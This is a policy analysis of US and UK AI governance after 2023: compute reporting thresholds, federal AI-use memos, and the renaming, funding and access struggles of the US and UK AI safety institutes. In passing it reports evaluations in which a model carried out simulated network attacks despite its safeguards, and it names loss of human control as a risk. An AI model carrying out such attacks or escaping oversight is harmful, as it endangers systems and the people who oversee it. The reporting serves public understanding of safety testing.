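When the Commerce Department proposed its rule, the largest model on the list had used about half the threshold amount of computing power. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so one or two models may already have exceeded the threshold, which is consistent with the department's cautious wording, "all or virtually all".

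The first model that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) placed above 10²⁶ operations was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI released it in February 2025, a month after the revocation, so the company almost certainly did much of the training while the 2023 order was still in force. If the quarterly rule had also been in force, xAI's notice would have been due on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order.

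Officials had set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which exempted almost every developer at first but would cover more of the leading ones each year. The computing power used to train leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a developer at half the threshold would cross it in about five months. Given this growth, it was unsurprising that the duty was just beginning to apply to real models when Trump revoked the order.

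It is uncertain how many models have crossed the threshold since then. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) instead divided up the world's expected stock of computing power and forecast 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. Outsiders cannot make a reliable count because the leading companies usually keep their training compute secret from competitors. The quarterly reports would have given the Commerce Department much better information.

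One disclosure suggests that the forecasts may be too high. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes training done after a model's main training run, as backslashN (2026) pointed out on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, because McCandlish said only "most".

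McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same computing power. He warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss some capable models. If he is right, the Commerce Department would have had to lower its threshold to keep up with the most capable models. IT之家 also reported that Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026, although the company expected this to cover more of its own models than of most competitors'.

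The department seemed to expect to raise the threshold instead, writing that updating the technical conditions "may limit the number of additional impacted entities over time". If it had raised the threshold whenever more companies reached it, the duty would have stayed as light as it was in 2024.

The cluster reporting rule might have caught what the training threshold missed. The largest known AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. That is about seven times the cluster threshold. Amazon would at least have had to tell the government that the machines existed, whatever size of model Anthropic trained on them.

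### What the reporting duty added and what its end cost

In its fifteen months in force, the reporting duty gave the government some additional information but restrained companies very little. Seven leading companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models before release and to share information about risks, so most of the likely respondents had already agreed to the testing. The duty made disclosure to the government compulsory, extended it to security and future plans, and would have applied to companies that had promised nothing. The survey is the only round of compulsory reports known to have taken place.

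The expectation of repeal explains little of this delay, since answering a questionnaire requires no long-term investment. The government was responsible for the delay, because the Commerce Department took more than seven months after the survey to propose the rule and then ran out of time to finish it.

The new administration gave up almost nothing by dropping the reporting duty. There was no rule to repeal, and the people who stood to lose were future officials who would have wanted to know what companies were training.

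After the revocation, no federal rule required developers to tell the government about large training runs, although some companies continued to share models with the US institute by agreement. Other governments had partial substitutes. The European Union's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing possible "systemic risks", and California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, used the same 10²⁶ threshold as the 2023 order. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. None of these measures gave federal officials confidential notice of a training run up to six months before it began, as section 4.2 of the order would have done.

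### How much of the agencies' work was finished

Stanford HAI provides the best independent evidence on the 150 agency requirements. Its researchers checked the White House's claims against public information. After 90 days, the White House claimed to have completed 21 requirements due by then, and the researchers could confirm 11 (52%). After 180 days, in late April 2024, the White House claimed 69, and the researchers could confirm 49 (71%).

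These percentages are shares of the tasks the White House said were done, not of the whole order. The 49 tasks behind the 71% figure are about a third of the order's 150. However, the researchers may have failed to confirm some tasks because an agency did the work and published nothing, which is likely for a report to the president on weapons risks.

By October 2024 the White House claimed that agencies had completed more than a hundred actions, all on schedule. At the same rate of confirmation as in April, outsiders could have confirmed a little over 70 of them, just under half of the actions the order required. The claim that most of the work was done by January 2025 is plausible, since most of the deadlines had passed, but it rests largely on the government's own account, and nobody outside government has confirmed it.

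A count of tasks also gives appointing a committee the same weight as making every federally funded laboratory buy its DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. The unfinished tasks may therefore have mattered more than their share of the total suggests.

Agencies might have studied AI without Biden's 2023 order, and the first Trump administration had already told them to do some of this work. In a 2022 white paper, Stanford HAI and its partners examined how more than 200 agencies had carried out two of Trump's AI orders and a 2020 statute, and found "weak and inconsistent implementation". The same group described progress under Biden's order as significant and swift, and its public reporting as a clear improvement. Agencies probably did more under Biden's order because it had tighter deadlines and more White House attention than the earlier measures, but the surge of interest in AI after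 OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 also contributed.

Dropping the tasks took more of officials' time than dropping the reporting duty, because Order 14179 required a review. Studies that were already finished needed no further defence. NIST's guidance on generative AI stayed available, although its web page about the revoked order, *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, now has only one sentence, which says when the order was issued and rescinded.

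Ongoing work was more vulnerable. The revocation removed the requirement for yearly assessments of critical infrastructure. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security ended all memberships on its advisory committees, including those on the AI safety board that the 2023 order had created.

In May 2025 Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework for screening DNA orders. The new version was to encourage "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, the same words Biden's order had used. The new administration evidently shared this aim, but suppliers and laboratories that had prepared for the first framework now had to wait for another.

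### The memo on agencies' own use of AI

On 28 March 2024, the White House budget office issued memo M-24-10, which covered federal agencies' own use of AI, for instance to detect benefit fraud or help decide who gets a loan. An error in these uses can deprive somebody of money or liberty, even though they have little to do with frontier models. By 1 December 2024, agencies had to apply minimum practices to any AI that affected people's rights or safety, and stop using any system that fell short unless they obtained an extension or waiver.

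The memo stayed in force after Trump revoked the 2023 order. The budget office replaced it with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline. The new memo tells agencies to remove barriers to using AI and to publish strategies for using more of it, but its rules are closer to the old ones than this change in tone suggests.

| Practice | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
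| Chief AI officer in each agency | Required | Required |
| Yearly inventory of AI uses | Required | Required |
| AI subject to the strictest rules | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | A single "high-impact" category |
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Impact assessment | Required | Required |
| Independent evaluation | A separate practice | An independent review within the impact assessment |
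| Monitoring during use | Required | Required |
| Training for staff who operate the system | Required | Required |
| Human oversight | Required | Required |
| Human review or appeal of decisions | Required for rights-impacting AI | Required for high-impact AI, where appropriate |
| Consulting the public | Affected communities and the public | End users and the public, where appropriate |
| Plain-language public notice | Required | No separate practice |
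| Checking for and reducing discrimination | Required for rights-impacting AI | No separate practice, though the assessment covers civil rights |
| Telling people when AI contributed to a decision against them | Required for rights-impacting AI | Dropped |
| Letting people opt out in favour of a human | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Dropped |
| Deadline for the minimum practices | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

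The budget office kept the engineering practices almost intact. Most of the provisions it removed or weakened were protections that members of the public could have used. People can still appeal in many cases, but they are less likely to try if they never learn that software contributed to a refusal.

The new memo also gave agencies another sixteen months to put its version of the minimum practices in place. The original practices had been due seven weeks before Trump took office. The extension mainly benefited agencies that were behind, since those that had already complied had little reason to undo the work.

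Two statutes explain why there was a replacement. The AI in Government Act of 2020, which Trump signed in his first term, requires the budget office to issue a memo on agencies' use of AI and update it every two years. The memo must include good practice for reducing discriminatory effects. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. Trump could revoke Biden's order, but the budget office still had to issue a memo. The Defense Production Act permits a president to collect reports from companies but does not require it, so the reporting duty could end without a replacement.

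The 2020 act required the budget office to issue a memo by September 2021, but the office missed that deadline by two and a half years. It issued the memo, M-24-10, on the last of the 150 days that the 2023 order allowed. The order therefore seems to account for the memo's timing. It also seems to account for most of the specific practices, because the statutes require a memo and an inventory but do not list tests, monitoring or appeals.

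The budget office spent about ten weeks drafting the replacement memo, which was more work than either of the other two exits took, but still not much. The new memo does not by itself change what agencies do. Under either memo, an agency's own AI chief can waive a required practice for a particular system, so counting waivers would show more about the effect on the public than comparing the two texts.

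## The renaming of the US AI Safety Institute

The US AI Safety Institute, a small office in NIST, continued after the 2023 order was revoked and had never relied on the order's reporting requirement. It had no power to make a company hand over a model, change it or delay its release. It had access to new models because two companies had agreed to provide it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute and rewrote its mission in June 2025, but its staff continued much of the same work. The government weakened the institute more in 2026, when the White House removed a new director after four days and officials told the institute to stop publishing reports on the models it tested.

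### The agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced separate memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies also agreed to research how to measure models' abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

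Testing a model before release gives the developer time to fix a weakness before others can exploit it, and access after release lets the testers check whether the fix worked. But the agreements left every decision about a model with the company. NIST announced no minimum testing period and no penalty for companies that ignored the institute's advice.

The US and UK institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results in November and December 2024. According to NIST, the US institute had by then also drafted guidance to help developers measure and reduce their models' risks, and had helped launch an international network of similar institutes.

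### What Lutnick removed, kept and added

Lutnick announced the new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been justified as national security, and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The charge was odd because the office had no power to regulate. Carvao found the language somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick also promised that AI systems would meet national security standards.

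The tasks he listed are a better guide to what he changed. The table compares them with the aims that the institute and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in 2024. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* is one source for Kelly's aims.

| Subject | Aims announced in 2024 | Lutnick's list, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Risks to test for | "A range of risk areas" | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
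| Guidance | How to evaluate and reduce a model's risks | How to measure and improve security, plus help with voluntary standards |
| Advice to developers on safety improvements | Planned, with the UK institute | Not mentioned |
| Marking AI-generated content | An early focus | Not mentioned |
| Foreign models | Not mentioned | Evaluate their abilities, security flaws, hidden "backdoors" and use for foreign influence |
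| International competition | Not mentioned | Assess its state, and how widely people adopt foreign systems |
| Relations with other countries | Cooperation with allies | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of US technology, and ensure US dominance of standards |
| Parent agency | NIST | NIST |

The institute would still do the core of its old work, which was signing voluntary agreements, testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and writing guidance. Lutnick used the word "safety" only when giving the institute's old name. NIST (2025) confirmed a week later that the institute would stay inside the agency.

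The restriction to "demonstrable" risks could have mattered more than the new name, because a strict reading would exclude dangers that nobody has yet shown in a test. One such danger is a model escaping human control, which ministers in Seoul had ranked beside biological weapons. But seven weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which partly brought this danger back into the institute's work. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) says the plan advised the institute and two research agencies to prioritise research on keeping AI systems under human control and on understanding how they work. The plan also put the institute in charge of evaluating the national security risks of frontier models, and added nuclear, radiological and explosive weapons to the list of risks.

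Of the institute's new duties, opposing foreign regulation fit least comfortably with its testing work. A testing office is useful to other governments if they believe its findings are neutral, and they have reason to be warier of one that also argues for American companies' interests. NIST had long taken part in international standards work, so its staff had some experience representing American interests, but opposing other countries' laws is a more political job.

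### The wording of research agreements

NIST had begun to change its vocabulary before Lutnick's announcement. The institute ran a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations, whose members signed research agreements with NIST. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had revised the agreement, removing "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members and asking them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

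The report depends on Wired's account of a document sent to members, but it fits the administration's later public recommendations. In the AI Action Plan, the White House encouraged NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks. The agreement therefore probably changed roughly as Wired described. It is much harder to say whether members did different research as a result. A laboratory measuring how often a model gives dangerous answers can continue under either wording, while one studying whether a model treats racial groups equally has more reason to worry about its place in the programme.

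In May 2026 NIST also renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium. Here too the stated purpose changed more than the technical programme. NIST said it would focus on "AI innovation and adoption", but gave the consortium's six task groups different aspects of measurement and evaluation to work on.

### The work before and after

After the renaming, the institute's best-known publications shifted from tests of American models to evaluations of Chinese ones. It published its first evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025 and reported significant security vulnerabilities in them, according to a letter from Republican senator Ted Budd (2026). In November 2025 the institute evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the leading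 American ones. An evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro followed on 1 May 2026.

These evaluations were serious technical work. The most detailed example is a joint study with the UK institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers asked Moonshot's Kimi K3 to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In a second test, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

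The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone had told it to and given it access, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. They cautioned that the simulated network had no defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The same team could have done this study under the institute's old name, and much of it concerns what the institute would then have called safety.

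The institute reportedly kept testing American models even as its public reports shifted towards Chinese ones. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, cites two people familiar with the institute who said in July 2026 that it was still testing frontier models, as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety. In September 2025, OpenAI said that the institute had found security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which the company then fixed.

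Transformer pointed out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their newest models (GPT-5.6 for OpenAI, Mythos and Fable for Anthropic) list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the US institute. The American testers may have found less, or they may have reported their findings privately.

Other projects continued through both renamings. In February 2025 the institute agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations. The first result, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem, appeared in October 2026. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and the questions could serve either a legitimate chemist or someone making something dangerous. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tried it on about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when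 they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. This one benchmark took twenty months to produce, in a period when companies were releasing new models every few weeks.

The institute also kept writing guidance. According to NIST, after June 2025 it produced documents on the statistics of model evaluation and on monitoring AI systems in use, and agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI that federal agencies buy. The international network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and kept publishing advice on testing models.

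### Money and staff

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the institute in fiscal 2026, the same ceiling as in fiscal 2024. Transformer put its 2026 funding closer to $15 million because it included half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a government technology fund. The institute had between an eighth and a sixth of the UK institute's budget, depending on the figure used, and less than a third of its staff.

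The renaming did not bring a large cut, but the institute's responsibilities grew while its regular appropriation did not. It now had to assess foreign models as well as domestic ones, follow international competition, help write security standards for data centres, and help strengthen the government's response to AI incidents. The institute had about 30 employees before these additions, enough to do a few evaluations well, and each new duty takes people away from that work.

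### Removed directors and unpublished reports

The institute's independence weakened in the spring of 2026. In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its director, and the White House pushed him out four days later. *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites reporting by The Hill that he was removed because of his ties to Anthropic, which was in conflict with the administration. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July. The Commerce Department gave no reason, though PYMNTS reported that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then ran the institute in addition to his own agency, and it still had no permanent director in early November.

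The administration could have handled Burns's conflict of interest by keeping him out of decisions about Anthropic, his former employer. The institute tests models from Anthropic and its competitors, which is an ordinary reason not to give the job to an Anthropic researcher, but the administration must have known where Burns had worked before it hired him. His removal after four days gave other candidates reason to fear that a political dispute with a company could end their careers in government. The institute depends on scarce specialists, and they would be harder to recruit for some time.

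In June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had directed the institute to pause its public reports on model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. The pause was to last while agencies carried out an executive order Trump had signed on 2 June. Under that order, Budd explained, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency would develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models could carry out cyberattacks. Some of the officials' colleagues thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing.

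There is a reasonable case for secrecy, because by mid-2026 some models were so good at finding software flaws that a detailed public comparison might help an attacker choose one. Budd accepted that security agencies should be involved, but asked Cairncross and the White House science director to let the institute publish its findings where possible. He argued that this helps researchers outside government and warns American businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

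The pause was partial. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research. But the Kimi K3 study came out on 23 July, six weeks after the reported instruction. NIST also lists a published assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. On 24 November the institute asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do tasks they could not otherwise manage.

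The institute now publishes on a narrower range of topics, though. In a letter to Lutnick, Democratic representative Ro Khanna cited reports that it no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). The Kimi K3 study covers only cyberattacks. This omission is strange because the administration's own AI Action Plan had directed the institute to evaluate Chinese models for propaganda and censorship and to publish the results "as appropriate". If officials can quietly drop a task their own president ordered, they could drop the institute's other tasks too.

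The institute also became less visible inside government. In May the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation. The administration also imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The institute seems to have tested the model at issue only days before that model went offline, and Transformer concluded that the institute's evaluations had little influence on the decision. The White House did not name the institute among the agencies developing Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

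By November, officials had asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. Critics feared that political staff could soften or bury findings that embarrassed an AI company. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the institute more attention and money. Both could happen, and the informal arrangement makes it hard for outsiders to tell.

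Congress has had trouble getting information. Khanna asked Lutnick to explain, by 1 September, the removals and the publishing halt. In October, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her complaint concerned the whole department, but it suggests that the department faced few consequences for keeping quiet about the institute.

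### The second new name

The institute received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the autumn of 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The change probably came around the end of September, when NIST retitled its general AI page *Super intelligence*. Khanna still used the old name on 13 August, and by 28 October FedScoop was calling the institute "recently renamed".

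Only the name appears to have changed. On the institute's current web page, NIST still lists the task of opposing foreign regulation in almost the same words Lutnick used in 2025, with "SI standards" in place of "AI standards". The name could mislead people unfamiliar with the institute, because "superintelligence" as a technical term usually means AI far more capable than any human, and the institute also tests much weaker systems.

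### The bill to make the institute permanent

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill, sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, to establish the institute in law. The bill would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the initials CAISI.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is twice the maximum Congress had appropriated for 2026, but an authorisation only permits spending, and a separate law has to provide the money. Obernolte himself called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know how much the institute needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit on how many technical experts it could hire. Transformer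 attributed the low figure to the House's then $20 million ceiling on new spending.

The institute could do much the same work under the bill, with somewhat more money and a better chance of keeping its staff. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move it out of NIST or give it more powers. Some members have discussed moving it to the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and national security expertise, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is to promote business. A larger draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have the institute license independent auditors of AI models, but its provisions overriding state AI laws lost it the support of most Democrats.

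The full House does not appear to have voted on the narrower bill since June. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The same committee approved a bill for a similar centre in 2024, but it never became law.

If Congress had set the institute's mission in law, Lutnick could not have changed it with a press release. But the president would probably still have influenced the choice of director, and national security officials would still have had reasons to classify test results. Protecting the institute's independence would also take more specific rules, such as a fixed term for the director or a duty to publish findings unless an official explains in writing why not.

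### A new label, or a slow loss

Evidence from the first ten months after June 2025 mostly supports the view that Lutnick renamed the institute without changing its work. The institute kept its voluntary agreements, main subjects of testing and parent agency. It did add work, especially on foreign models, but much of that work was also useful for safety.

From April 2026, the evidence better supports the other view, that the institute was slowly losing capacity and independence. It most clearly lost stable leadership and control over what it published. Its capacity is harder to judge, because it kept some of the government's best technical staff and a wider set of companies agreed to testing that year. The institute apparently did not gain influence on Mythos and Fable as it lost independence, which weakens the argument that the White House took control because the testing had started to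 matter. That argument rests on the growing importance of reports on new models, which interested a few specialists in 2024 but could affect export controls by 2026.

The 2025 renaming showed early, and at almost no risk to officials, that they could redefine the institute without much resistance. But it would be a mistake to blame the renaming for the 2026 losses, which came ten months later. The White House could have removed a director or stopped a report whatever the institute was called.

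The institute's original commitment added modestly to the testing that OpenAI and Anthropic already did on their own models, and had promised the White House in 2023 that they would do. The institute, which could restrain companies only by persuading them, gave them a second set of testers, gave the government its own knowledge of unreleased models, and briefly gave the public independent results.

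Lutnick only had to issue a press release and accept some criticism to rename the institute. He needed no vote or new regulation, and the companies had no reason to object because he kept the parts of the institute they found useful. He probably kept the institute more because closing it would have caused practical problems than because of any attachment to the Biden administration's commitment.

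## The renaming of the UK AI Safety Institute

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, renamed the UK institute almost four months before Lutnick renamed the American one. Both institutes tested models that companies gave them voluntarily, but the British one had several times the money and staff. The British government had promised in 2024 to give its institute a permanent legal basis and to pass binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. The institute kept nearly all its work under the new name, and its funding later grew. Ministers never introduced the promised law, and in December 2026 the business secretary argued against one.

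### The announcement in Munich

Kyle announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris summit declaration. His department said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) that the name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

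The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child abuse. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research. The government's new Sovereign AI unit, not the institute, had negotiated it, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised to keep working with the institute on testing.

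The department added that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", but Kyle said that its work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Kyle went further ten days later in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), calling the listed risks the priorities that the team had "always focussed on".

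In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. One of them, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He gave this instruction a few weeks after China's DeepSeek had released a leading model that anyone could download. The institute's work would also extend beyond deliberate misuse. Kyle warned that some risks might come "from the models themselves", and wrote that the country must not ignore them.

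### What the institute stopped doing

Some of the trade press saw a larger change than Kyle admitted. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* called it a significant shift in the institute's mission, away from ethical issues and towards countering cyber threats. That was partly wrong, since the government had also listed biological and chemical weapons. SC UK's *More Than a Name* compared the announcement with the original mission, which was to examine new AI systems and find out what each could do. The new mission was less open-ended because it specified which harms mattered.

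The institute's stated remit did narrow. When Rishi Sunak's government launched it in November 2023, it said the tests would cover risks ranging from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to humanity losing control of AI. The institute did a little work on social harms, and its early results, from February 2024, included a finding that image generators produced racially biased pictures. But its next results, in May 2024, already left out bias, nine months before Kyle dropped it from the remit. They covered five language models and dealt with chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, the ability to act autonomously, and how easily users could get around safeguards.

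Kyle's word "always" was therefore a slight exaggeration. The renaming ended a small line of research on bias that the institute had mostly left behind, and made a revival unlikely. Someone refused a loan by a biased system has some reason to regret this, especially if the department's other programmes do not test the newest models. Freedom of speech had never been one of the institute's main subjects, so disclaiming it did not change its work. Kyle may have wanted an American audience to hear the disclaimer, since US Vice-President JD Vance attacked European governments, including Britain's, over free speech at the same conference that day.

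The institute's later work fits Kyle's description fairly well:

| Subject | Before the renaming | Afterwards, to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Main subjects of testing | Still main subjects |
| Crime | Not a separate programme | New team with the Home Office |
| Loss of human control | Tests of autonomous abilities | Continued, with a new fund for alignment research |
| Effects on society | A small study of bias | Large experiments on persuasion; no focus on bias |
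| Models tested | Five in the May 2024 results; joint reports on two more by December 2024 | More than 30 in total by April 2026 |
| Chinese and open-weight models | Few published results | Regular comparisons with the leading closed models |

The total of more than 30 models comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), and includes every model tested since the institute began. It shows that testing continued, but not how thorough each test was. Companies were also releasing models more often by then, so a rising count doesn't necessarily mean that the institute tested a larger share of them.

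In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's website still described its goal as helping to make advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial". One project featured there found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months. The site also featured a study in the journal *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people, a subject at least as close to social harm as to national security. The institute evidently still used "security" as a broad term, since an office that dealt only with crime and terrorism would have had little reason to study persuasion.

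The institute's funding also suggests that ministers did not rename it to wind it down. Transformer's comparison of the two institutes implies that the British one had roughly $80–90 million a year in 2026. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, promised it an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. It would raise the institute's annual budget by a little under half if spread over four years, or almost triple it if spent in one.

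Funding for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, is a particularly good test of whether the institute's priorities changed with its name, because this research is far from ordinary police or military work. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million alignment research fund whose partners included Anthropic and Amazon. Sixteen months later, the institute's directors were still warning the prime minister about losing control of AI.

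The research institute AI Now raised an objection other than the narrower remit. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, feared that the government would use "security" testing to approve models for military use before they were ready. She argued that such models have security flaws that are hard to fix and can leak sensitive training data. She wanted evaluators to be insulated from the government's partnerships with industry.

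Nothing published since shows the institute approving an unsafe model for military use, though results of that kind would probably be secret. Khlaaf's worry about independence has become more pressing. The October package that gave the institute £120 million also created a government biosecurity laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The institute tests both companies' products, and a government that relies on their gifts has a reason to avoid embarrassing them, even if nobody asks a tester to soften a report.

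### The international network

In November 2024, the US launched a network of safety institutes with nine other founding members. In December 2025, its members also dropped "safety" from its name, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK institute became its coordinator.

The network's original plan covered joint research, common testing methods, guidance, and help for countries with less expertise. Its members had also run joint exercises, in which several institutes tested the same model to see whether their results matched. The new name describes the technical part of that programme, which the members continued. They gave up very little by changing the name, because the network had never had the power to bind companies or member governments. The members chose a title that the American and British governments could both use. Not all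 of them had turned against the word "safety", since Canada and Japan still had it in the names of their national institutes.

### Access that depends on goodwill

The institute's greatest weakness under either name was that it had no right to access models. According to Computer Weekly, a committee of MPs was concerned in 2024 about reports that some developers had not given the institute models to test before release, although companies had agreed at Bletchley to do so. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, said the next government should be ready to legislate quickly if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed.

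The institute's access to models then improved without a law. In a debate on 20 May 2026, published by Westminster Brief, a minister told MPs that the institute was one of the few laboratories in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they released their models. The minister gave Anthropic's Mythos as an example.

Less than four months later, Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.1, without British testing. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. British observers feared that only the US government would review frontier models in future, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

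On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share these models with the UK institute until American officials had tested them. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) cites Politico reporting in which a senior US official said this was the policy for "every new frontier model". Neither company confirmed the request. If they complied, the institute could still examine the models eventually, but too late for its findings to affect the release.

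The institute seems to have regained at least some access. On 3 December, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told Parliament, in answer to a Conservative MP, that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (Reed and Elmore, *USA: Anthropic*, 2026). He did not say whether this meant all of them. The institute had also recently found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026), so it was still testing advanced American models at some stage.

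### How the law slipped

In November 2024 Kyle said that Labour's promised AI law would come within the next year and make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. In January 2025 ministers still planned to consult on it by the spring, but they appear never to have opened the consultation.

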